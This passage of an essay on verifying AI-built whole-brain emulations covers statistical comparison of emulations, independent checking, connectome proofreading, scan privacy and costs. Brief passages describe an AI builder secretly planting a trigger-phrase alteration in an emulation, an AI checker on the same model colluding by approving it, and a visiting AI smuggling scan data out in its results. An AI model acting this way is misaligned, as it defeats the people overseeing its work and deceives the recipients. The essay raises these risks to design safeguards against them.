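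Strong input can also keep the two emulations' activity aligned. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from layer 4 neurons in mice as they touched things with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in millisecond-long periods after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Layer 4 neurons are close to the whiskers' input, so neurons deeper in the cortex may well be less regular.

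*Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* (2021) notes that a cortical neuron in a dish can fire with very reliable timing when an experimenter stimulates it directly, so most of the variability in a living brain comes from the network. Checkers are therefore more likely to find a detailed match if they compare small parts of two emulations and control the input.

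### Measuring one emulation's own spread

To compare whole emulations after they have diverged, checkers first have to measure how much one emulation's behaviour varies from run to run. They could run emulation A many times, changing the starting state by a tiny amount each time, and record the range of its behaviour. They would then run emulation B and check whether its behaviour falls inside that range. For example, if the average firing rate in some region is between 4.8 and 5.2 spikes per second in nearly all of A's runs, a rate of 5.1 in B is unremarkable, but 6.5 needs an explanation.

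Climate scientists have worked out this method in detail. When they move a climate model to a new computer, rounding changes and the simulated weather soon differs from the original. They used to run the model for about 400 simulated years and ask a senior scientist whether the climate looked right. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced this with a statistical test:

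1. They ran the accepted version 151 times for one simulated year each, changing the starting air temperatures by around 10⁻¹⁴ each time.
2. They took 120 atmospheric variables from each run and averaged each one over the whole globe and the whole year.
3. Many of these variables rise and fall together, so the researchers converted them into uncorrelated combinations called principal components. They kept the 50 that explained the most variation and calculated how much each one varied across the 151 runs.
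4. They ran the new version three times. A component fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the original average.
5. The new version fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The components matter because two values can each be normal but make an abnormal combination, such as heavy rain with no clouds. The pass rule is lenient because a normally distributed component is more than two standard deviations from its average 4.55 per cent of the time. With 50 components, about 90 per cent of good runs would therefore have at least one failure.

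*The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the false-alarm rate. If a component has a chance r = 0.0455 of failing in one run, its chance of failing in at least two of three runs is 3r²(1 − r) + r³, or 0.6 per cent. The chance that three or more of 50 components do so is then about 0.35 per cent. Baker and colleagues found a rate of 0.5 per cent in practice, so the test would wrongly reject about one good version in 200.

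### How well the climate test works

Baker and colleagues tried five changes that should not affect the climate, such as using a different compiler, and all five passed. They also tried 11 changes to the model's physics that they expected to matter, and ten failed. The one that passed mostly affected extremes such as heavy rainfall, which hardly show up in a yearly global average. Some results were borderline. The unchanged model failed on three of eight other computers, and when the researchers repeated the test on two of those three, it sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

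An early version of the test also led developers to a real bug in the code that simulates clouds. The bug appeared on only one of their supported machines.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues compared the ensemble test with a simple measurement of differences. They rewrote a few lines of another atmospheric model, once correctly and once with a deliberate counting mistake. After six simulated hours, the typical difference in horizontal wind from the original was 0.1243 for the correct version and 0.1244 for the faulty one, so the size of the difference barely distinguished them. The ensemble test rejected the faulty version every time and the correct one only 0.2 per cent of the time.

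If B falls outside A's range, the error could equally be in A, because the test can't show which of two versions is right. On one computer, a setting that rounds once instead of twice made the model fail in 88 per cent of trials, though fewer roundings should in theory make it more accurate.

### What changes for a brain

Two builders' emulations would almost certainly fail a test this strict. In the second atmospheric model, changing any of four settings by 10 per cent caused a failure every time, and some much smaller changes did too. Builders who infer synaptic strengths separately will probably disagree by more than that. The climate test is meant to check whether two programs run the same model, but two separate reconstructions are different models.

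It would help if checkers widened A's spread beyond rounding by including the alternative versions of A, described earlier, that resolve the scan's uncertain connections differently. If B is outside the range that rounding produces but inside this wider one, the two emulations differ by no more than the scan's uncertainty allows.

A wide range can also hide a bad emulation. If A's runs vary so much that they cover almost every possible behaviour, almost any B will fall within their range. Checkers should run both emulations many times and compare their spreads as well as their averages.

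The averages used to compare the emulations also have to suit the brain. Price-Broncucia and colleagues warn that global averages once hid the effect of changes to an ocean model. Similarly, averaging activity over a brain region would hide a swap between two neurons that fire equally often but connect to different muscles.

Tests that measure more variables need more runs. For a newer version of the climate model with 275 usable variables, Price-Broncucia and colleagues recommend 1,800 runs. To choose the settings for a new model, they suggest starting with ten runs per variable, so a test using 1,000 measures of brain activity might need 10,000. This many climate runs is practical because Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, cut each run from a simulated year to four and a half simulated hours.

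Short runs may also be important for ethical reasons. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that there is no agreement on the moral status of an emulated person. If emulations can have experiences, running 10,000 copies for a year each and then deleting them would be very hard to justify, but runs of a tenth of a second might be acceptable.

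### Comparisons before and after divergence

If both emulations start from the same state, their activity should agree closely for a short time. Checkers could copy every voltage and synaptic state from A into the matching parts of B, run both for 20 milliseconds, and compare the spikes. In the earlier example, a difference grows only about 7-fold in that time, so a large mismatch probably comes from the reconstructions rather than from chaos. Repeating this from thousands of starting states would show which neurons' spikes regularly differ. Checkers would have to leave out neurons that have no exact match in the other reconstruction, or estimate their states.

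A short window can't contain a whole thought or decision, so checkers also need tests that work after the emulations have diverged. They could give both emulations the same stimulus hundreds of times and compare each neuron's average response, or silence the same neuron in both and see whether the effects match. Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain emulation lacks standard evaluation criteria, and they want future tests to include controlled disturbances and behaviour in a body as well as predictions of activity.

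For decisions, checkers should compare how often each emulation makes each choice. Suppose A accepts a job offer in 60 per cent of runs and declines it in 40 per cent. Two runs of A will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single disagreement between A and B is weak evidence that the emulations differ. If B accepts in only 20 per cent of 1,000 runs, the two emulations clearly differ.

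Comparing the two emulations part by part can help locate the cause. Checkers could record all the signals entering one region during a run of emulation A, play them into the same region of both emulations, and compare the outputs. Differences elsewhere in the brain then can't affect the result. Checkers could repeat this with smaller pieces, down to single neurons. If both emulations model a neuron the same way, its outputs should match closely when the inputs are identical. If they don't match, checkers can re-examine that part of the scan.

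### When a difference is small enough

Failing to find a difference between two emulations doesn't prove that they are equivalent, because the test may have been too weak. Suppose emulation A chooses the safer of two bets 70 per cent of the time and emulation B does so 68 per cent of the time. The checkers don't know these true rates and have to estimate them. They decide beforehand to accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points, a limit called the *equivalence margin*. The table shows the typical 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference.

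| Runs of each emulation | A's rate minus B's, in percentage points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −11 to +15 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | −2 to +6 | Undecided |
| 10,000 | +0.7 to +3.3 | Different, but by less than the margin |

With 100 runs, an ordinary statistical test would find no significant difference, and a careless checker might report that the emulations match, though the results would also fit a difference of 15 points. With 10,000 runs, the same test would find a significant difference, but one too small to matter by the checkers' own standard. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is small enough. The emulations pass only if the whole interval lies inside the margin, so a builder can't pass by running too few tests.

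Choosing the margin is harder than doing the statistics. One guide is how much the original person varied. If someone took the same memory test on ten days and scored between 41 and 47, it would be unreasonable to reject an emulation for scoring 44 when another scored 45. But day-to-day variation is a generous margin for comparing averages, because an emulation whose average is three points lower has a lasting deficit rather than an occasional bad day.

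Checkers who set a margin only for each separate measure can also miss a large total difference. An emulation might be slightly more anxious, forgetful and slow, with each change inside its margin, and still seem like a different person to friends. So checkers should also set margins for combinations of measures. They should fix all the margins before seeing any results, since a builder who chose them afterwards could make almost any emulation pass.

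Linssen and Koene suggest a broad set of tests, including statistics of neural activity, standard tests of memory, language and planning, and questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original person, not to score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. They say that nobody has established which tests are necessary or which scores are adequate, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

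### What these comparisons leave unsolved

Rare behaviour is the hardest to compare. As with the samples of agreed synapses, 3,000 runs of an emulation without a violent outburst would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If a builder had altered an emulation to respond to a particular phrase, millions of runs without that phrase would not reveal the change. Comparing activity over short windows might work better, because it could show that some neurons respond differently even if the behaviour never occurs, but only if a test happens to activate those neurons.

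Learning causes slow changes that short tests can't detect. If an error in B makes its synapses weaken by an extra 0.1 per cent a day, a one-day test will probably miss it, but after a year they will be about 31 per cent too weak. But in a longer test, two copies of the same emulation will have different experiences and gradually become different people, so after a year, checkers would have to compare B with the whole range of people that copies of A had become. That range might be so wide that only a very serious fault would stand out.

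There is also no agreed way to decide which differences matter. One person might accept losing some skill at chess but not the memory of a parent's voice, and another might choose the opposite. Linssen and Koene expect people and organisations to make different compromises between cost and accuracy. An emulation that has already changed can't reliably judge whether the change was acceptable. People could state their priorities before their brains are preserved, but few could foresee every kind of difference.

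Two emulations can match each other on every test and still both differ from the original person. If both builders share a wrong assumption, as in the earlier glutamate example, both emulations may show the same change in temperament, and B's results will then fall well within A's range. Detecting this requires information about the person, such as test results, recordings of brain activity and accounts from people who knew them. Most of it has to be collected while the person is alive. They also have to take the tests on several days, because a single score doesn't show how much their results normally vary.

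## Outside checkers and public release of scan data

Engineers who build only one version of a critical system often have a separate organisation examine it, a practice called *independent verification and validation* (IV and V). Its track record is in software, mainly for spacecraft and weapons, not in brain reconstruction. But anyone who receives an emulation would also need to find a checker they can trust.

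### Three kinds of independence

IEEE (2005), the engineers' association, defines three kinds of independence in its Standard 1012:

- **Technical.** The checkers took no part in development. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools.
- **Managerial.** They belong to a separate organisation and decide what to examine, how and when. They report to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval.
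- **Financial.** The developers do not control their budget.

IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition of the standard. NASA applies the same three tests in *SWE-141*, a page of its software handbook, and also bars checkers from belonging to any company associated with the developer.

The older edition rates five common arrangements. The last column gives a rough equivalent for an AI builder.

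| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | For an AI builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Full | Full | Full | The recipients hire a separate organisation with its own AI |
| Modified | Full | Partial | Full | One company manages the whole project and picks the checker |
| Integrated | Partial | Full | Full | A separate organisation works alongside the builder's team |
| Internal | Partial | Partial | Partial | Another department of the developer does the checking |
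| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | The builder's own team checks that it followed procedure |

IEEE says that systems whose failure could kill people generally require the classical form. But the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further checkers are from the developers, the longer the developers wait for their findings.

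### What NASA's checkers find and cost

NASA set up its independent verification programme after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), reviewers learned two years after the accident that the company that wrote the Shuttle's software had also been checking it. They recommended that people outside the Shuttle programme check it instead.

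The Shuttle's managers later tried to end the independent checks, arguing that the reduction in risk was not worth the money. The checks cost $3.2 million of the roughly $100 million spent each year on developing and assuring the software. A National Research Council committee disagreed with the managers, and NASA kept the checks. But the committee also found that the checkers had good technical independence and little managerial or financial independence. The Shuttle programme funded and directed them, and a board within NASA controlled which functions they could investigate.

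In May 1992, the crew of the space shuttle Endeavour were trying to reach a stranded satellite when the routine that calculated their engine firings failed to find a solution, because it stored the shuttle's position and velocity with more digits than the limits it checked them against. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before staff on the ground sent up a value that worked. One of the two checking contractors had concentrated on ascent and descent, and looked at other software only when the programme raised a pressing issue. The committee recommended examining some "non-critical" functions too, because this one had caused a critical situation. If a builder of brain emulations could choose which brain regions were checked, the checkers might miss an important fault in the same way.

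The evidence that NASA's checkers find real problems comes mostly from NASA. It says they found issues in Shuttle and Space Station software well into operations, despite the work of the agency's best engineers. In the 2022 financial year, the programme closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects. We can't tell from these figures how many of the risks would have caused a failure, or how many others the checkers missed. A better test would be to compare similar projects with and without outside checkers, or to plant errors in the software and see how many the checkers find.

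The programme spent $37.5 million in the 2013 financial year, a third of it on facilities and administration. In 2014 it had 273 staff but could afford to check only 13 of the 17 projects that NASA had selected. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it some other way. Beard reported in The Dominion Post, a West Virginia newspaper, that there was a proposal to cut the budget from $43.3 million to $13.8 million in 2026. Even when developers don't control the checkers' budget, whoever funds both can still cut it.

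### Checking the work or doing it again

A second builder reconstructs the whole brain, so comparing the two reconstructions can expose an error anywhere in them. A checker usually examines only part of the first builder's work, but can also ask whether the builder was given the right task.

The Endeavour fault came from mistaken requirements. According to the National Research Council, the developers' own inspections mostly compared two descriptions of the same software, such as a module's requirements and its design. They generally did not check whether the requirements suited the hardware and software the program would run on. Two teams that wrote the routine from those requirements could both have reproduced the fault.

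Suppose a reconstruction of a block of tissue contains 900 tracing errors and lacks 100 gap junctions because the specification never mentioned them. A second builder using the same specification makes 100 of the same tracing errors and avoids the other 800. Comparing the two reconstructions reveals those 800 errors but none of the missing gap junctions. A checker who examines a random 5 per cent of the block would find only about 45 tracing errors, but someone who read the specification critically could notice that gap junctions were missing everywhere.

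A checker also sees the builder's answer, which may make a plausible mistake harder to notice. One remedy is to have the checker trace a fibre from the images before seeing the builder's version. This slows each check but gives some of the benefit of a second reconstruction at the places that matter most.

The Shuttle's checks cost about 3 per cent of the software budget, whereas a complete second version might cost nearly as much as the first. A project that can afford a second builder should still pay for a checker, because the two builders may share a specification that nobody else has questioned.

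### When the checker is also an AI

People may need AI help to check a capable AI builder's work. The tests in the engineering standards cited above apply fairly well to AI builders, though the standards were not written for them.

A checker that runs on the same underlying model as the builder fails the technical test, even if another company operates it. Because it has the same training, it will tend to make the same mistakes, as the closely related language models described earlier did. If the builder altered the brain deliberately, the checker might have the same reason to approve the alteration. Giving the checker a new name or a sceptical prompt changes little. A checker that another developer trained from scratch is better, but it may still have learned from the same labels or from the first builder's output.

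IEEE and the National Research Council allow checkers to share some tools with developers when separate ones would be impractical. The checkers must then test the shared tools to make sure they don't hide errors. If only one AI could read brain tissue well enough, a project could apply the same rule and test the AI on planted errors and on tissue for which the correct reading is already known. That would show how well the AI finds the kinds of error in the test, but it would not make the AI independent.

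Managerial independence means the builder's developer can't write the checker's instructions, choose its samples or see its findings before the recipients do. The developer also should not be able to update the checker's model during an investigation. Financial independence has to cover computing power as well as money. If the developer rents out the machines the checker runs on, it can end an unwelcome investigation by raising the price or withdrawing them.

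### Standard tests for emulations

Checkers also need an agreed standard. The tests that Linssen and Koene propose for emulations, described earlier, include many established psychological ones. In the N-back test, for example, someone watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, they name the colour a word is printed in, which is harder when the word "red" appears in green. Other tests would cover the emulated person's professional skills.

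Linssen and Koene suggest checking the tests themselves by splitting a test in two to see whether both halves give similar results, and by comparing tests that claim to measure the same ability. They also recommend testing an emulation soon after it first runs, before life without a biological body changes its personality and goals. They want law and ethical standards to set a minimum level of fidelity, with clear liability for defects.

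A fixed, public set of tests would be easy to prepare for. A builder could adjust an emulation until it scored correctly on the N-back test and leave it wrong in ways that nobody measures. It would be safer to publish the types of test and the pass marks but keep the questions secret. To allow tests of private memories, the person could record questions and answers before their brain is preserved and leave them with the checker. The best questions would concern events that appear in no letter, photograph or message that a builder could have seen.

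### Three ways to organise proofreading

Outsiders can check a brain map more thoroughly if they can see the scan images. Fly researchers have tried several ways of deciding who may see and correct a map.

FlyWire opened its map to any fly researcher soon after the project began in 2019. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories joined, and more than 200 of them made over 100 edits each. The second public release took 3,013,513 edits at an average of 79 seconds each, or about 66,000 hours, which is the basis for the 33 person-years given earlier.

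The project was open, but newcomers had to train on a practice copy of the map and pass a coordinator's test before they could change the real one. It first invited volunteers from the top 100 players of EyeWire. Paid proofreaders, who did most of the routine work, practised on an average of more than 200 cells with known answers. Academic laboratories tended to correct the neurons they were studying. *Neurotransmitter classification* credits 100 people with about 1.37 million edits to an early set of 27,706 neurons. That is nearly half as many edits as in the later release, which has five times as many neurons.

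Before FlyWire, laboratories traced neurons in the same FAFB scan by hand under a membership arrangement. Such an arrangement lets members divide up the neurons and keep unfinished results within the group, but outsiders can't correct tracings they haven't seen. Google's team compared some experts' tracings with its segmentation and found that even experts' work can need correcting.

A closed, paid team proofread the hemibrain, and spent more time on that part of a brain than FlyWire did on a whole one. FlyWire reports similar accuracy. The two projects used different microscopes and segmentation software, so comparing them is not a fair test of open against closed proofreading. A closed team can also publish its results openly, as Janelia does with its male fly data, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with credit.

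There is little evidence on the quality of the volunteers' work. FlyWire's second round of proofreading gave one average score for neurons from the central brain, not separate scores for volunteers, academics and paid staff. Researchers should be able to calculate separate scores, because the software records every edit. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest using this history to estimate accuracy. If later proofreaders reversed 2 per cent of one group's edits and 6 per cent of another's, the second group's work would deserve a closer look, unless that group had taken on harder neurons.

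Conflicts over cell types are easier to see. FlyWire members attached 133,700 labels to 114,209 neurons, and a neuron can carry several labels that disagree. Contributors' names are visible, so anyone who disagrees with a label can ask the person who added it. The team says settling such conflicts has made the classification more accurate, but it does not report how many conflicts there were.

The 2023 preprint of the FlyWire paper says that the map would stay open so that people could correct errors as they found them. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* shows that the map grew from 127,978 neurons to 139,255 between the first two public releases. Most of the neurons missing from the first release were light-sensing cells that proofreaders had not finished, so this growth does not measure how many mistakes they had made.

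The most important error the community found was a mirrored scan rather than a tracing mistake. Three members who knew fly anatomy noticed it. More proofreaders without that knowledge could have corrected thousands of neurons and still missed it.

### Outsiders when AI does most of the proofreading

The first EyeWire had more than 100,000 players. Its successor is a much larger map of a mouse retina. *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and 11 volunteers, who proofread more than 25,000 of an estimated 100,000 cells over 12 months.

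Better segmentation partly explains why so few people could do so much. The median bipolar cell, a small neuron that passes signals from the light-sensing cells, needed no edits, though a person still had to spend two minutes checking it. The median ganglion cell, which sends signals on to the rest of the brain, needed 41 edits and took 39 minutes. Ströh and colleagues say that many typical errors, such as two different kinds of cell joined at one point, were easy for people to spot. If software can fix those, the remaining errors will be harder to recognise, and untrained volunteers will contribute less.

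To sort cells into types, the team trained a classifier on experts' labels, then had experts recheck every cell where the classifier's answer differed from the label. This uses the experts' time efficiently, but it would probably not catch a misconception that the classifier had learned from them.

Outsiders may therefore help more by bringing different tools and knowledge than by doing more of the same work. A laboratory that studies memory might find that a reconstructed hippocampus can't store anything, even though each connection looks reasonable. Another developer could run its own builder on the scan. Both would look mainly at whatever interested them, so the project would still need to pay people to check randomly chosen places.

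Size limits what outsiders can do with a public scan. FAFB, a 106-terabyte scan of a fly brain, would take about a day to download at 10 gigabits per second. A scan of even a small mammal's brain could reach an exabyte, which would take about 25 years at the same speed. Most people who wanted to check a whole human scan would have to run their software where the data is stored.

### What someone could do with a human scan

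Releasing a fly's brain scan doesn't threaten the fly's privacy, but a complete human scan might contain a person's memories. Linssen and Koene point out that someone with access to an emulation could record its whole brain's activity and use decoding tools to read its thoughts and experiences. Anyone with the scan and a good builder could secretly make an emulation and do this. They could also run many copies, question them for passwords, or force them to work. Linssen and Koene also describe an attack that uses a virus to torture an emulated person until someone pays a ransom.

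A stolen scan is worse than a stolen password because nobody can change the scan afterward. If no AI is good enough yet to build an emulation from the data, a thief can keep it until one is. The scanned person's memories may also reveal the secrets of other people who never agreed to a scan.

Eckersley and Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that open development is probably safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may be more dangerous if computers are unavoidably insecure. Their argument was about the technology, so it gives some support to publishing a builder's code and methods, which let outsiders look for faults, but much less to publishing one person's scan.

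### Between secrecy and publication

| Arrangement | Checks that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps everything secret | Only its own |
| It releases separate fragments | Local tracing, synapse detection, and comparison of builders on the same fragments |
| Outsiders work inside a secure facility | Nearly all, including a second reconstruction and test runs |
| Several custodians must approve access | The same, if enough of them agree |
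| The person sets the terms | Whatever they agreed to |
| Anyone can download the scan | All, for those with enough storage and computing power |

Even small fragments of the scan would give outside checkers a lot of data. A thousand cubes of tissue, each 50 micrometres wide, would make up about a ten-millionth of a human brain. At the density of the mapped mouse cortex, they would contain about 65 million synapses, far more than the 300,000 that checkers would need in the earlier sampling example. Several outside groups could reconstruct the same cubes and measure how often the builders made the same mistake.

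Outside checkers who have only the released cubes of scan data could not run the brain or check whether an axon that leaves a cube reaches the right cell several centimetres away. The cubes should not touch, and the project should limit how many it ever releases, so that nobody can piece a region together. The developer must not choose the cubes, since it could pick the cleanest tissue. A public lottery could pick them after the custodians have published the image fingerprints, so that nobody could swap in better images.

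A secure facility would keep the scan on its own machines. Outsiders would bring their software and take away only their results, such as a list of doubtful joins. This allows a much fuller check, but the facility's operator decides who gets in and what may leave. An operator that belonged to the developer would fail the managerial test. A visiting AI could also hide parts of the scan in its results, so someone would have to inspect and limit what it sends out. Strict limits might stop an honest checker from publishing the images that prove a mistake.

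Dividing control among custodians reduces the risk from any one of them. Software can split an encryption key into five parts so that any three will unlock the scan. If each custodian has a 5 per cent chance of having its part stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three parts is about 0.12 per cent. But if all five custodians use the same storage software, one flaw could expose every part. Once checkers unlock the scan, the key no longer protects it, and its safety depends on the facility.

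The person should consent before any of these arrangements begin, and could consent to some uses and not others. They might let anyone use fragments of the scan, but allow only two named organisations to make a full reconstruction and limit test runs to a second. Consenting by brain region would be harder, because nobody can yet say which connections hold which memories. If the person refuses a second reconstruction, the recipients cannot compare the results of different builders and should treat the emulation as less well checked.

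The emulation may later want different terms. If it has the person's memories, it has a strong claim to decide who sees the scan. If it objected to sharing, a secure facility could close access and custodians could refuse to unlock the data, but nobody could recall copies that strangers had already downloaded.

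## What a second reconstruction costs for a mouse and for a human brain

Builders can only be compared if someone pays for more than one reconstruction. Nobody has reconstructed a whole mammalian brain, so every cost given for a mouse or human brain is a forecast. Some of these forecasts come from people who are developing the methods whose costs they estimate.

### The mouse estimates

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. As Schons summarises it, imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project might take 17 years. Payne reports that, in the same estimate, aligning and segmenting the images would cost $400 million a year for two years.

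Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report but say only that proofreading could cost more than $1 billion. Different wage assumptions probably explain much of the gap. Wellcome expects proofreading to take 100,000 person-years, or about 200 million hours. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that outsourced proofreaders earn $10 an hour, which would bring the total to $2 billion. A total of $7–21 billion implies $35 to $105 an hour, which is closer to the full cost of employing trained staff in a rich country.

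Costs per neuron vary even more. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues put it at $400. For the mouse's 70 million neurons, that comes to $70 billion and $28 billion, both far above Wellcome's estimate, which works out at less than three hours per neuron. But the $400 figure is for the local axon of a pyramidal cell in the cortex, one of the hardest things to trace. Only about 8.6 million of the mouse's neurons are in the neocortex, while some 52 million are in the cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny.

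*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects that reconstruction will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost about $70 million and a human brain about $86 billion.

### What has changed since 2023

The biggest reported improvement comes from PATHFINDER, Google's proofreading software. Besides the 84-fold gain in speed, its developers report about a tenth as many errors on axons as with the best earlier software. Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, which implies an old rate of 800. At the old rate, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 310,000 person-years, three times Wellcome's estimate of 100,000. At the new rate it would take about 3,700, assuming the rate refers to hours of human work. That is only 27 times less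 than Wellcome's estimate, so dividing Wellcome's cost by 80 may be too optimistic. PATHFINDER's result also comes from unusually good images of mouse cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it still has to be validated on other data.

Protein barcodes might save as much. Payne, whose non-profit is developing them, predicts they will cut the cost of a mouse connectome at least 100-fold. Schons thinks that barcodes, expanded tissue and PATHFINDER together could deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though the same essay later gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions for the first one. Each extra barcode colour also adds the cost of taking and storing another full set of images.

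Current work is much smaller in scale. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a $150 million programme of 11 projects to develop tools for mapping whole brains. The Allen Institute leads one of its centres, which plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain, in five years. It plans to use two microscopes with 91 electron beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

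### The price of a second builder

A second builder can use the first one's scan, so its cost relative to the first depends on how much of the budget went on scanning. Suppose scanning a mouse brain costs $250 million and proofreading costs $7 billion. One reconstruction then costs $7.25 billion, and a second adds another $7 billion, or 97 per cent. If software makes proofreading 80 times cheaper, a second reconstruction adds only $88 million, or 26 per cent. (With the 27-fold saving implied by PATHFINDER's speed, it would add 51 per cent.)

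This sum leaves out Wellcome's $800 million for alignment and segmentation, and the $1 billion or more that Payne says it would cost to keep a mouse brain's raw images in the cloud. The table includes both.

| Costs included | First reconstruction | Second adds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and manual proofreading | $7,250 million | $7,000 million | 97% |
| Scanning and proofreading at an eightieth of the cost | $338 million | $88 million | 26% |
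| The same, plus alignment and segmentation | $1,138 million | $888 million | 78% |
| The same, plus storage | $2,138 million | $888 million | 42% |

Once proofreading is cheap, computing becomes the main expense of a second reconstruction. Payne says newer methods can segment images for a tenth to a hundredth of Wellcome's figure, which would lower the cost further. The two builders could also save money by sharing one set of aligned images, but any misalignment could then cause errors in both reconstructions.

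Even the last row omits the cost of developing the second builder, inferring cell properties, and running and testing the emulation. It also omits the cost of settling conflicts, which would add about $29 million if agreement were 99.9 per cent and labour cost $35 an hour.

Schons expects later mouse connectomes to cost tens of millions of dollars each, because the first project will have paid for the microscopes. That estimate is for mapping another mouse. Reconstructing the same mouse a second time requires no microscopes, so already having them doesn't lower the cost.

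### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed while treating a patient's epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells in it. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells.

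*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay written with help from an AI model, calculates that 86 billion neurons at this rate would take about 300 billion hours, or $3 trillion at $10 an hour. If an 84-fold saving found in mouse cortex holds for the whole human brain, the cost would fall to about $36 billion.

The essay puts scanning at very roughly $100 billion with today's electron microscopes. It suggests that $4 billion might be enough with expanded tissue and faster light microscopes, but nobody has yet combined the two at the necessary resolution. Counting only scanning and the cheaper proofreading, a second reconstruction would add about 26 per cent to the cost in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. The percentage is higher in the second case because scanning is cheaper, while the second reconstruction costs the same in dollars.

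Computing could cost much more than either. Scaling Wellcome's $800 million by volume gives $1.9 trillion for one human brain, which the savings Payne describes would reduce to $19–190 billion. Schons simply multiplies the mouse figures by a thousand, and expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions.

### Whether anyone can keep the raw images

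The cubic millimetre of human cortex produced about 1.4 petabytes of images. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.7 zettabytes, or 1.7 million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming 10-nanometre voxels of two bytes each. They also cite a forecast that the world's digital storage would total about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so one person's scan would fill more than a tenth of it. Wellcome estimates 500 petabytes for a mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about twice that.

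Published storage prices differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue took 1.4 petabytes* puts the cost of storing a human scan at $50 billion, or about $31 per terabyte. Payne's figure for a 500-petabyte mouse scan works out to about $2,000 per terabyte. At that price, storing a human scan would cost more than $3 trillion. The lower price probably covers little more than the drives, while the higher one probably covers several years of cloud rental.

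Zanichelli and colleagues describe software that shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to reconstruct. At that ratio, a human scan would take up about 13 exabytes (13,000 petabytes) and cost between $400 million and $27 billion to store at the two prices above. But this compression has only been shown to preserve the detail that current reconstruction software uses. If it blurs something that later turns out to matter, every builder working from the compressed images will lack it. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping enough raw data to show the vesicles and other small structures inside cells, in case an emulation needs them.

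Payne suggests processing images as they arrive and storing only a compact version. Particle physicists already do something similar at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where experiments can produce about a petabyte of data per second and filters reduce this to about 50 terabytes. But physicists who discard something useful can collide more particles, whereas a brain that has been milled away cannot be scanned again. Once the images are gone too, no second builder can start work, and nobody can settle a conflict or look for a structure that the specification left out.

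If a project can't afford to keep all its images, both builders should process each block before anyone deletes it. The project could then keep the blocks on which the builders disagree, along with a random sample of the rest. Keeping 1 per cent of a human scan uncompressed would take about 17 exabytes. But some errors only become visible once the blocks are joined. For example, a reconstructed cell might turn out to have two cell bodies several centimetres apart, and the images of the false join between them might already be gone.

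### Reconstructing part of the brain twice

A second builder could reconstruct a random sample of the brain instead of all of it. If the sample is a fraction f of the brain, and a type of fault occurs at k randomly scattered places, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The table uses the $888 million from the earlier example and assumes that cost is proportional to the amount of tissue.

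| Share reconstructed again | Cost for a mouse | Chance of catching a fault at a single place | Places needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.9 million | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1% | $9 million | 1% | 300 |
| 10% | $89 million | 10% | 29 |
| 50% | $444 million | 50% | 5 |

One per cent of a mouse brain contains about a billion synapses. Reconstructing a sample that size a second time will usually reveal any kind of error that occurs at least three times per billion synapses, provided the second builder doesn't make the same error. It will almost certainly miss a single deliberate alteration. A billion-synapse sample from a human brain would reveal errors that occur at the same rate, but the human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses, so nearly 500,000 errors of one kind could go unnoticed there.

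The sample should include whole neurons as well as blocks of tissue, so that it also tests long-range connections. Tracing whole neurons would be affordable because a flood-filling network could skip all images except those along each neuron's path.

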